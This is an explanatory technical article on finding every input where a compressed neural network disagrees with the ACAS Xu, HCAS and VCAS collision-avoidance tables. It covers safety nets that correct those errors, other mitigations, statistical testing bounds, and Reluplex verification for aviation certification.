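# Finding every input where a neural network controller is wrong, and what this contributes to safety assurance

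## What counts as a wrong prediction in a controller that copies a reference?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. For some safety-critical machines, engineers have worked out the right action for every situation in advance and stored the answers in a large table, where the controller looks them up. A neural network is a mathematical function whose numerical parameters a training program adjusts so that its outputs match examples. It can replace the table using a fraction of the memory, and it will reproduce most of the table's decisions but get some wrong.

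Researchers have studied this problem most fully in aircraft collision avoidance. Large aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and instructs pilots to climb or descend when one comes too close. Its logic is a large set of rules that assume pilots respond predictably. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) points to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. One crew descended on an air traffic controller's instruction, against the TCAS advisory. TCAS did not reverse the other aircraft's advisory, and the two aircraft collided. The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a team, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to develop a successor called ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). ACAS Xa is for large crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu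 is for unmanned ones.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of scores. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty. A *state* describes where the two aircraft are and how they are moving at one moment. An *action* is an advisory, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every state that might follow, because nobody knows exactly how either pilot will fly. Each step also carries a reward or a penalty. The penalty is large for a near mid-air collision and small for an alert, and there is also a penalty for reversing or strengthening an earlier advisory.

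Dynamic programming then turns the model into scores by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. At that moment the scores are easy to assign: very bad if the aircraft are in the same place, acceptable otherwise. One time step earlier, the score of an advisory is its immediate reward or penalty plus the average score of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The same calculation then gives the scores for the step before that. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the general form of the update, which the computer repeats over all states:

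Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, R is the reward, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows. The sum runs over all possible next states and the maximum over all advisories a′. The discount factor γ makes the calculation converge. For an early vertical version of ACAS X, Kochenderfer and colleagues computed a table of about 300 MB in about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

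In flight, the system takes new sensor measurements about once a second, estimates the current state, looks up the score for each advisory and issues the one with the highest score. It excludes advisories that conflict with the previous one, such as a climb immediately after a strong descent.

### The memory problem

The table grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu has seven: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting grid has 120 million points with five scores at each, which takes more than 2 GB. The designers had already shrunk the table by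 a factor of 180 to reach that size.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to hold the table. They compare this with the 512 MB in the latest variants of a widely known flight management computer made by GE Aerospace. Certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues looked for a representation under 120 MB that could run on older equipment.

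They tried simpler methods before using a neural network. Linear regression's errors were about as large as the variation in the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 MB picked a different advisory from the table at more than 6% of grid points. A 2.4 MB neural network reduced that to 2.02%, but took fifty times as long as a table lookup. They solved this by training 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, so that only one has to run at a time. Pagetti (2023), describing work on ACAS Xu at the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, reports an overall reduction from 4 GB to 3 MB.

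### HCAS and VCAS

Parts of the ACAS X family were not public when Julian and Kochenderfer began their verification work, so they built two open-source stand-ins modelled on early versions. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) gives turning advisories and VerticalCAS (VCAS) gives climb and descent advisories. Most of the openly reproducible results on finding a network's errors concern these two systems. The table lists the versions that Christensen and colleagues used.

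| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 5: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right | 9: clear of conflict, do not climb, do not descend, and six climb or descend commands of differing strength |
| Networks | 40: one for each pairing of 5 previous advisories with 8 time values | 9: one for each previous advisory |
| Inputs to each network | distance, bearing, relative heading | relative altitude, own vertical rate, intruder's vertical rate, time |
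| Grid points per network | 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 |

Across all their networks, that makes about 2.2 million grid points for HCAS and 36.5 million for VCAS.

Results from different papers on HCAS and VCAS are not always comparable. The 2019 networks agreed with their tables 97.9% of the time for HCAS and 94.9% for VCAS, but the 2019 version of HCAS had a slower intruder and a shorter maximum range than the 2026 version, and the 2019 VCAS networks omitted the intruder's vertical rate. Both systems are also much smaller than the real systems they stand in for. HCAS holds each aircraft at a single speed, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid over the full operating range would have about 1.2 billion states for each ACAS Xu network, roughly four orders of magnitude more than an HCAS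 network covers. They present their results as a demonstration of method on a reduced system.

### The disagreement set

Let X be the operational design domain, the range of conditions and input values for which the designers intend the controller to work. For ACAS Xu, Pagetti takes X to be a predefined range for each input. Let T(x) be the advisory that the table gives for input x, and N(x) the advisory that the network gives. The disagreement set is then

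D = {x ∈ X : N(x) ≠ T(x)}

that is, every input in the domain for which network and table give different advisories.

The form of D depends on X. If X contains only the grid points, D is a finite list, and the agreement rate is 1 − |D| / |X|, where the bars denote the number of points in a set. An error rate of 2.02% on the 120 million points of the ACAS Xu table therefore puts about 2.4 million points in D. If X also contains the values between grid points, D consists of regions, and T needs a rule for inputs that the table does not store. Julian and colleagues used the nearest grid point. A different rule would change T, and therefore D, even with the same table and network.

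We also need a rule for ties, because two advisories can share the top score. In one worked example, Kochenderfer and colleagues break a tie between climbing and descending by choosing to descend. Without a fixed rule, some members of D would be there only because two programs break ties differently.

The definition does not involve scores, which matters because a network can get the scores wrong and the advisory right, or the reverse. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

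| Advisory | Table's score | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −9.0 | −9.1 | −12.0 |
| Weak left | −3.2 | **−3.0** | −6.0 |
| Weak right | −7.0 | −7.0 | −9.5 |
| Strong left | **−3.1** | −3.2 | **−5.5** |
| Strong right | −8.0 | −7.9 | −11.0 |

Network A's scores are all within 0.2 of the table's, but it gives "weak left" where the table gives "strong left", so this input belongs to D. Network B gives the same advisory as the table even though every one of its scores is off by at least 2.4.

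Let g be the gap between the table's best and second-best scores at some input. If the network misses every score there by less than g/2, it chooses the same advisory as the table, because the best advisory's score falls by less than g/2 and every other score rises by less than g/2. In the example, g is only 0.1, so Network A's small errors were enough to change the advisory. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Network B violates it by a wide margin but still chooses the table's advisory because its errors are all in the same direction.

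Julian and colleagues found that the two best scores are close together in many states of the real table. A network trained to minimise the average squared score error matched the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time. They then put the heaviest training penalty on underrating the best advisory or overrating another, and the figure rose to 90–94%.

Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks on a target of 1 for the table's best advisory and 0 for all the others, instead of on the table's scores. These networks don't estimate the scores, but D is just as well defined for them.

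Ignoring the scores is safe only if the rest of the system never uses them, and the full ACAS Xu does. Because its sensors are noisy, it averages scores over several weighted estimates of the current state. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each. Its designers can also adjust scores in flight, for example by lowering the score for "clear of conflict" after a strong turn so that an alert does not end too early. When Julian and colleagues applied these adjustments, the table's advisories shifted as intended, but the network's shifted much less because training had widened the gap between the network's best and second-best scores. Comparing unadjusted advisories one state at a time would have missed this difference. Assessing a claim about D therefore requires knowing where in the system the developers compared N with T.

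### Three meanings of "incorrect"

An advisory can be incorrect just because it differs from the reference. Christensen and colleagues require, as the main functional requirement for the network in their system, that its output agree with the reference table for every state in the discretised input space. They note that this is stricter than an accuracy target, which a network can meet while failing on particular inputs.

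A prediction can also be wrong because it breaches a stated safety property, such as "if the intruder approaches from the left, advise a strong right turn". Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of this kind on early ACAS Xu networks with Reluplex, a tool that either proves a property or finds an input that breaks it. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "sanity checks" because they constrain single outputs and do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart over time. A network can satisfy all of them and still differ from the table on inputs they don't cover.

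Harm in flight is different from a wrong prediction. For VCAS, a near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally of each other, which depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines failure for the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the aircraft. In its ACAS Xu model, the system fails if the intruder ever enters a 500 ft circle around the aircraft that carries the controller.

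Disagreeing with the reference table does not always make a network less safe. If the network advises a weak turn instead of a strong one while the intruder is still far away, the difference may never matter, and in some simulated encounters the network's different choice avoided a near mid-air collision. Agreeing with the table does not guarantee good advice either. During their project, Julian and colleagues discovered that the ACAS Xu table itself too often marked an encounter as clear and then had to alert again, and they switched to an updated table. A network that copied the old table perfectly would have had the same fault, even though its set of disagreements would have been empty.

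From here on, *error* means a disagreement with the reference unless otherwise stated, and a *hazardous disagreement* is one that can lead to an unsafe outcome in operation. This narrow meaning of error is practical because anyone with both the table and the network can check for errors one input at a time. Clavière and colleagues point out that engineers usually have no complete specification of what a neural network should do, only a set of examples. A lookup table that covers the whole domain is therefore an unusual advantage.

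It also matters for certification, in which an aviation authority decides whether equipment meets its safety requirements. One requirement is that a catastrophic failure should be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour. Developers can support their case with an assurance argument, a structured account of a safety claim and the evidence and reasoning for it. If the authority already accepts the table, a natural claim is that the controller gives the table's advisory everywhere in its domain. The agreement rates show that this is false for the network on its own, so the developers have to find the exceptions and handle them, for instance with a safety net that stores the table's answers for those inputs.

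## Why must errors be located before they can be mitigated?

Designers can add a fallback that overrules the network where it is wrong and gives the table's advisory instead. In flight, the fallback has to determine whether the network is wrong for the particular distance, bearing and heading it has just received. An agreement rate does not show which states the network gets wrong, because it is a single number for the whole domain.

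If the fallback took over at random for a share q of all inputs, an error rate of ε would fall to (1 − q)ε. The ACAS Xu network in the previous section has an error rate of 2.02%, so using the fallback on a random 2.02% of inputs would lower the rate to 1.98%. The rate reaches zero only at q = 1, when the network never runs and the aircraft has to carry the whole table.

The average also does not show where the errors are. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) measured how often several networks agreed with the ACAS Xu table, first over the whole table, then only at distances below 20,000 ft, then only below 500 ft. Agreement fell as the distance shrank. The task is easy far from the intruder. Beyond 10,000 ft, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave that answer would be right 95% of the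 time. Below 5,000 ft, the table gives "clear of conflict" in only 15% of states, "strong left" in 38% and "strong right" in 36%. An error there can turn the aircraft the wrong way with little time left to correct it.

Two features of the table make short range difficult. The scores of competing advisories are nearly equal at very short range, so a small score error can change the advisory. Scores also change abruptly below 5,000 ft, sometimes jumping from 0 to 15,000, and small networks reproduce gradual changes better than steep ones.

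Even the agreement rate depends partly on how the designers spaced the grid. In the HCAS grid that Christensen and colleagues used, distances extend to 56,000 ft, but 18 of the 32 distance values are 5,000 ft or less, so 56% of the grid points fall in the nearest 9% of the range. The same network would have a different agreement rate on evenly spaced points.

### How a safety net works

Damour and colleagues proposed a safety net, a small extract of the table that covers only the inputs where the network fails. Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) developed a general data format for such extracts in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*. The first complete implementation that others can reproduce came with the 2026 work on HCAS and VCAS. The safety net involves four steps, two before flight and two during it.

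1. The developers compare the network with the table over the whole domain and record every disagreement. They can do this for every grid point, as in the 2026 work, or for every box between neighbouring grid values, as Damour and colleagues did.
2. For each recorded input, they store the table's answer. A VCAS entry holds the relative altitude, the two vertical rates, the time and the correct advisory. The entries sit in a search tree, which splits them repeatedly along one coordinate so that software can find a given entry without reading them all.
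3. In flight, the software rounds the current state to the nearest grid point and selects the store that belongs to the previous advisory. The check module looks for the point in that store.
4. If the point is there, the controller issues the stored advisory. If it is not, the controller runs the network and issues the network's advisory.

At the invented input from the previous section, Network A gives "weak left" and the table gives "strong left". The developers store the input's distance, bearing and relative heading together with "strong left". When an encounter later passes through that grid point, the check module finds the entry and the aircraft receives "strong left". A second later the state may have moved to a neighbouring grid point with no entry, and the aircraft receives the network's output again.

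The check module relies on a list of errors that the developers completed before take-off. It never examines the network's output, so it misses any error that isn't on the list.

### Missed errors and unnecessary entries

Let S be the set of inputs in the safety net. The combined controller C is then

C(x) = T(x) if x is in S, and C(x) = N(x) otherwise.

The controller gives the table's advisory for every input in S and the network's advisory for all other inputs. The network's advisory is wrong exactly when the input is in the disagreement set D, so the remaining errors are the inputs in D that are not in S. No errors remain if and only if S contains all of D.

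S may contain inputs beyond those in D. If the developers store an input where the network was already right, the controller reads the correct advisory from memory instead of calculating it. Pilots would notice no difference, and the extra entry takes up about 280 bytes in the VCAS implementation. But if the developers miss an error, the controller gives the wrong advisory every time an encounter reaches that input, and the claim that it fully agrees with the table is false.

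Because of this asymmetry, a search method may flag an input whenever it cannot show that the network is right, but it must never clear an input without grounds. Damour and colleagues could have stored every box that their fast first check left undecided, but they ran slower tools on those boxes to find out how many they could safely leave out.

Unnecessary entries are harmless only while there is memory for them. If a search flagged one correct input for every real error, the VCAS safety net would grow from 223 to about 444 MiB. This would barely fit into the flight management computer's 512 MB, and nothing else could run on it. Flagging every input would be safe, but the aircraft would have to store the whole table again.

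### Memory and speed

The amount of memory depends on the size of the networks, the number of stored inputs and the number of bytes for each. Christensen and colleagues report these figures for their final systems:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored answers | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Share of grid points left to the networks | 99.65% | 97.77% |
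| Mean time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20.2 µs | 46.4 µs |

The VCAS networks are wrong at only 2.23% of grid points, but the grid is so large that this amounts to about 810,000 entries, compared with roughly 7,500 for HCAS. The search tree takes up most of the space. Storing only four 4-byte coordinates and a 1-byte advisory would reduce each entry from 280 bytes to 17, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that this change alone would reduce the VCAS total to 20 MiB.

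The safety nets are smaller than the tables they replace by factors of about 6 for HCAS and 9 for VCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer put the VCAS table at 1.22 GB, and at the same four bytes per score, the HCAS table takes about 41 MiB. The reported reductions are larger, at almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, because they are measured against the 4 GiB ACAS X table.

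At this scale, a plain array with one byte for each grid point would be even simpler. Since the final networks give no scores, the array would return the same advisories without any network. It needs no coordinates, because an entry's position identifies its grid point. It would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either safety net as built.

The case for a safety net therefore depends on larger systems and on systems that need the scores. At an estimated 1.2 billion states for each full-range ACAS Xu network, the array would take 1.2 GB per network. Leaving aside the network's own size, a safety net takes less space than the array if the error rate is below about 6% with 17-byte entries, or below 0.36% with 280-byte entries. Even with compact entries, a 2% error rate at full scale would take roughly 500 MB per network, because each entry would also need coordinates for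 the two speeds.

Christensen and colleagues point out that even their worst network would yield a correct controller, because stored answers replace every remaining wrong output. Better training reduces the number of answers that must be stored but does not affect whether the controller agrees with the table. At full scale, though, that number may determine whether anyone can build the system.

Speed is less of a constraint. Both systems run in less than a ten-thousandth of the one second between advisories, averaged over 5,000 samples per network on a fast desktop processor. Certification would require knowing the longest possible run time on flight hardware, but the margin is large.

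In Damour and colleagues' system, the networks take up more memory than the stored errors, as in HCAS but not VCAS. They studied a reduced case with fixed speeds and no time left until loss of vertical separation. Each flagged box needs 24 bytes for the coordinates of two opposite corners, and the boxes take up about 4 kB in total for each of the two network designs they selected. They describe this as an order of magnitude less memory than the networks need.

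Christensen and colleagues give very different figures for the same study, with 122 to 218 MB of networks and 39 to 162 kB of table extracts. Part of the gap could come from what each paper counts, since 24 bytes cover a box's corners but none of the scores inside it. The network figures are harder to explain, because one of the two designs has six hidden layers of 50 nodes. That is 13,305 parameters, or about 53 kB, so even 45 such networks would need only 2.4 MB. The smaller figure also fits the stated order-of-magnitude ratio. In both papers the networks take up most of the storage, but the sizes in megabytes are not a safe basis for comparison.

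### What other mitigations need to know

A safety net leaves the network unchanged and works around its errors. Developers can also change the network, change its scores in flight, restrict where it operates or supervise it. These options differ in what someone must know beforehand.

| Mitigation | What developers must know first | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net | every input where network and table differ | the table's advisory throughout the searched domain |
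| Retraining | nothing, though known errors help | nothing until a new search |
| Provable repair | the inputs to correct and the right answers | the right answers at those inputs |
| Online penalty | where an advisory is unwanted, and its lead over the others | only what a new analysis of the changed controller shows |
| Narrower operating domain | a region without errors | the table's advisory inside that region |
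| Network built to satisfy a rule | the rule and where it applies | the rule, wherever it applies |
| Runtime monitor | a test that software can run in flight, and a safe substitute action | the tested condition |

Retraining can lower the number of errors, but it can also introduce new ones. Each parameter of a network influences its output over large parts of the domain, so an adjustment that corrects one advisory can change another that was right. Chance also affects how many errors remain after training. Christensen and colleagues trained each network five times on the same data and kept the run with the fewest errors.

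A list of errors applies only to one exact set of parameters. If developers retrain the network and keep the old safety net, some entries become unnecessary, which does no harm. But the new network may also be wrong at inputs where the old one was right, and the list doesn't include those, so the developers have to repeat the whole search.

Provable repair is more targeted. It calculates a change to the network and a proof that the changed network gives the required output at specified inputs or throughout specified regions. Developers have to identify those inputs or regions first, just as they do for a safety net. The proof covers only what they specified, so they have to search the rest of the domain again.

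An online penalty lowers the score of an unwanted advisory during flight without changing the network's parameters. The penalty corrects a wrong choice if it is larger than the wrong advisory's lead over the right one. Network A scored "weak left" at −3.0 and the correct advisory, "strong left", at −3.2, so a penalty of just over 0.2 on "weak left" would be enough. But wherever "weak left" is the right advisory and leads by less than 0.2, the same penalty creates a new error. To avoid that, designers have to know which inputs need the penalty and apply it only to those.

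Julian and Kochenderfer use penalties to keep the aircraft apart, not to make the controller agree with the table. When they allowed the aircraft a wider range of manoeuvres, their analysis found potentially unsafe encounters. They show that designers can make the controller provably safe by adding penalties in flight or by reducing the penalty for an alert. The alert penalty is part of the reward function used to compute the table, so reducing it changes the reference table, and a list of disagreements with the old table no longer applies.

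Narrowing the operating domain works if the errors lie in a part of the domain that the aircraft can avoid. Designers could, for example, exclude speeds at which the network performs badly. They can't exclude short distances, where Damour and colleagues found the lowest agreement, because a collision avoidance system is meant for those situations. They would also have to search all of the remaining domain to claim that it has no errors.

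### Which claims need no list

Developers can build a network to satisfy a rule, or supervise it with a monitor, without listing its errors. This seems to contradict the idea that errors must be located first.

Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, start from the observation that verification tools can show whether a network breaks a rule but do nothing to stop it. Their networks satisfy the rule before, during and after training. A rule has the form "if the input lies in region A, the output must lie in set B". For one rule, the method combines two networks:

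F(x) = ς(x) · G₀(x) + (1 − ς(x)) · G₁(x)

G₀ is an ordinary network. The last layer of G₁ can only produce outputs in B. The function ς(x) is 0 inside region A and approaches 1 as x moves away from it. Inside A the first term is zero, so F(x) equals G₁(x) and the output lies in B whatever the parameters are. Outside A, G₀ contributes more to the output as x gets further from A.

With several rules, each combination of rules that can apply together has its own network. Each set B must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of its members is also in the set. At any input, only networks that satisfy all the applicable rules have a weight above zero, and convexity ensures that their weighted average satisfies those rules too. In the worst case, c rules require 2ᶜ networks, although many combinations never occur in practice.

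Mell and colleagues applied this to part of VCAS. Their rule forbids any advisory that would lead to a state where no later advisory could prevent a collision. Earlier VCAS networks had broken this rule at thousands of inputs. The table shows the results for two previous advisories.

| | Agreement, previous advisory "clear of conflict" | Rule broken | Agreement, previous advisory "climb at 1,500 ft/min" | Rule broken |
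|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.87% | 0.22% | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Network built to satisfy the rule | 96.69% | 0% | 94.78% | 0% |

The constrained networks no longer violated the rule, even though nobody had listed the violations, but they still gave a different advisory from the table at 3.3% and 5.2% of inputs. Even if every violation by the ordinary network was also a disagreement with the table, violations made up at most 7% of its disagreements after "clear of conflict", and the rule did not apply to the rest.

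In principle, the same construction could enforce full agreement by requiring the network to give the highest score to whichever advisory the table gives. But to calculate ς(x), the software would have to know whether x lies in the region where the table gives a particular advisory, such as "strong left". It would need the table on board, which would make the network unnecessary.

Runtime monitors have the same limitation. A monitor tests each advisory before the controller issues it and substitutes another action if the test fails. Software can test a rule about future collisions using the current state and the equations of motion. But testing agreement with the table means checking whether N(x) = T(x), which again requires T(x) for every input. A safety net avoids this because its developers make the comparison in advance and keep only the results that matter, so its check module is in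 effect a monitor with a precomputed test.

A monitor could instead use the network's scores to flag inputs where the network might be wrong. Suppose no score is off by more than δ. The previous section's argument about the gap g also works in reverse, so the table agrees with the network wherever the network's best advisory leads by more than 2δ. All disagreements therefore lie where the lead is 2δ or less, and a monitor can recognise those inputs without a list.

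To find δ, however, developers must know the largest score error anywhere in the domain, which requires a complete comparison with the table. They also need an answer for every input the monitor flags, including many where the network was right. The method does not work for the 2026 networks, because they do not estimate scores. It would work poorly for those of Julian and colleagues, because their training widened the gap between the best and second-best scores, even where the best-scoring action was wrong.

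So the objection is correct for claims about a stated rule or about the safety of the aircraft's path. For instance, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse results from control theory to prove that network controllers are safe, even over unlimited time. Such a proof does not require the controller to agree with any table. But if the claim is that the controller gives the table's advisory everywhere, a rule or a safety proof cannot replace the list.

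Developers may prefer the agreement claim because authorities have already accepted the table as part of the ACAS Xu standard. Damour and colleagues argue that the ten properties Katz and colleagues checked are not enough for certification, partly because nobody had linked them explicitly to that standard. But a network that agrees with the table also reproduces any faults in it. A safety claim does not depend on the table being right, but it does depend on a model of how the aircraft can move. Julian and Kochenderfer found their potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed that model.

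Developers could combine the two approaches by putting a network built to satisfy a collision rule inside a safety net. If their search then missed an error, the aircraft would receive an advisory that differs from the table's but still satisfies the rule.

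## How does finding every error differ from testing and from proving there are none?

Developers who want to claim that a controller gives the table's advisory for every input usually already have other evidence, such as test results or proofs of individual safety properties. Neither provides the list of errors that a safety net needs.

Suppose the input is the range, meaning the distance to the intruder, from 0 to 100. The table stores "turn" at every multiple of 5 up to 40 and "clear" at every multiple from 45. Between stored points, the reference uses the nearest one, so it switches from "turn" to "clear" at 42.5. The network switches at 43, so it gives "turn" where the reference gives "clear" from 42.5 up to 43, and the two agree everywhere else.

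Suppose a tester picks 100 ranges uniformly at random. The error covers 0.5% of the domain, so each test misses it with probability 0.995, and all 100 miss it with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Testing the 21 stored points would also miss it, because the network and table agree at both 40 and 45. Testing values close to 42.5 would expose the error quickly, but in a real table the advisory changes across surfaces in several dimensions, so there is far more boundary to test.

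A failed test at 42.7 shows that the network doesn't always agree with the table, but not how far the problem extends. A second network that was also wrong from 70 to 80 could produce the same counterexample. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues make this point about verification tools in general in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. When a tool finds two networks unsafe, one may have a small faulty area around the counterexample while the other has faults all over its domain.

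A verifier, a program that reasons about all inputs in a region at once, can prove the property "turn whenever range is below 20". The proof covers all of the infinitely many values below 20, but not ranges of 20 or more. If the developers use the verifier to check for full agreement from 0 to 100, the proof fails, and the verifier returns one counterexample, or nothing if it runs out of time.

Identification returns the interval from 42.5 to 43.

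| Result | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passed tests | agreement at those 100 ranges | every other range |
| Counterexample at 42.7 | an error at 42.7 | how many other errors there are, and where |
| Proof of "turn whenever range is below 20" | no exception below 20 | ranges of 20 or more |
| Sound identification of 42.5 to 43 | agreement everywhere outside the interval | whether every flagged range is really an error, unless the search confirmed that too |

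An identification is sound if the flagged set S contains the whole disagreement set D, the same condition under which a safety net leaves no errors. The network and table then agree on every input outside S, so a sound identification also proves that there are no errors among the inputs it does not flag. Conversely, if someone proves that the network and table agree throughout a region, flagging everything outside that region is a sound identification, though it may flag many inputs unnecessarily.

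Proving that there are no errors and identifying every error differ in how the region is chosen. For a proof, the developers choose a region in advance and the verifier checks whether it is free of errors. For an identification, the search has to find a region that it can confirm is free of errors, and the region should be as large as possible to keep the flagged set small. Developers could turn a failed proof attempt into an identification by flagging a small interval around each counterexample and running the verifier again on the rest, but they would know the list was complete only when a run succeeded.

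### What tests without failures show

Passed tests can still support a statistical claim. Let p be the probability that the network gives a wrong advisory on a randomly chosen input. Then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. If p were larger than this bound, n passes in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. Marzari and colleagues use the same relation in the form 1 − Rⁿ = α, where R is the share of inputs that behave well and α is the confidence. This relation goes back to a 1942 result by Wilks and requires no knowledge of the function under test.

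After 100 passes, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, which is consistent with the true rate of 0.5%. Lowering the bound to 0.5% would take about 600 passes, but 600 tests would have had a 95% chance of finding the error.

The numbers are much larger for ACAS Xu. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the encounters were independent and none of them had failed, the bound on the failure rate would be two per million encounters. This figure can't be compared directly with the requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because an encounter is not a flight hour. Showing that a system meets that requirement from failure-free flight hours alone would take about three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

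The bound also assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions the controller will meet in operation. The tester in the example chose all ranges with equal probability. If aircraft in service spent 20% of their time at ranges between 42.5 and 43, the network would be wrong 20% of the time, even though the test result put the figure below 3%. It is also easy to choose tests that are not independent. Sixty states from one minute of flight resemble each other, so they provide much less evidence than sixty separate tests. If developers retrain the network after a failure and then repeat the same tests, the passes are not fresh evidence, because the tests have influenced the network.

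The disagreement set does not depend on how often each input occurs. If traffic patterns change, the error rate in service changes with them, but the list of errors stays the same.

### How Reluplex proves or refutes a property

Before 2017, dedicated tools could verify only very small networks, such as ones with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues checked has 300 hidden nodes. Every hidden node computes a weighted sum and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A node is *active* when its sum is positive and *inactive* when it is negative.

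If the active nodes were known, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could decide whether any input breaks the property. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, far too many to try one by one.

Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it can leave most of these choices open. It searches the stated region for an input that breaks the property. Each node has one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after, and the two values can be temporarily inconsistent during the search.

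1. Reluplex gives every variable a trial value.
2. If a value lies outside its permitted bounds, Reluplex moves it back and adjusts others so that the linear equations still hold.
3. If a node's two values do not fit the ReLU rule, Reluplex changes one of them.
4. If it has had to repair the same node five times, it splits the problem into two cases, with the node active in one and inactive in the other.
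5. It stops when all the values fit together, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has ended in a contradiction, which proves the property.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes max(0, x) in one node and max(0, −x) in another, then adds the results. Reluplex has to determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. All values start at 0, so the output is too low and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The first node's output must then also rise to 0.5. That node's incoming value is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and the equations force x to 0.5. The second node now receives −0.5 and correctly gives 0. All the constraints now hold, so Reluplex has found the input 0.5 without splitting the problem into cases.

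On larger networks, much of the saving comes from tightening the bounds on node values during the search. If a node's incoming value cannot be negative anywhere in the region, the node is always active and never needs a split. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the nodes, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

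These proofs could be wrong because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Reluplex measures the accumulated rounding error and corrects for it, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Why the ten properties do not establish agreement

Below are the ten properties and their outcomes. In the early networks that Katz and colleagues used, the lowest score marks the best advisory.

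| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder at least 55,947 ft away and much slower | score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| 2 | as in property 1 | "clear of conflict" does not have the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| 3 | intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, approaching | any turn | 42 | 42 proofs |
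| 4 | intruder 1,500–1,800 ft ahead, moving away more slowly | any turn | 42 | 42 proofs |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | "strong right" | 1 | proof |
| 6 | intruder at least 12,000 ft away and not ahead | "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | timeout |
| 8 | large vertical separation after "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample |
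| 9 | intruder near, after "weak right" | "strong left" | 1 | proof |
| 10 | intruder at least 36,000 ft away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | proof |

Of these 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. Checking property 6 on one network took 50 hours.

Even if all 171 had succeeded, the networks could still differ from the table in many places, because no property refers to the table. Property 5 covers ranges from 250 to 400 ft, a narrow band of bearings and an even narrower band of headings. This is about six billionths of the input space, taking the ranges in property 7 as the full space, and the check applies to only one of the 45 networks. Properties 3 and 4 accept any turn, so a network satisfies them even if it advises "strong left" where the table gives "strong right". Properties 1 and 2 restrict a score but leave the choice of advisory open.

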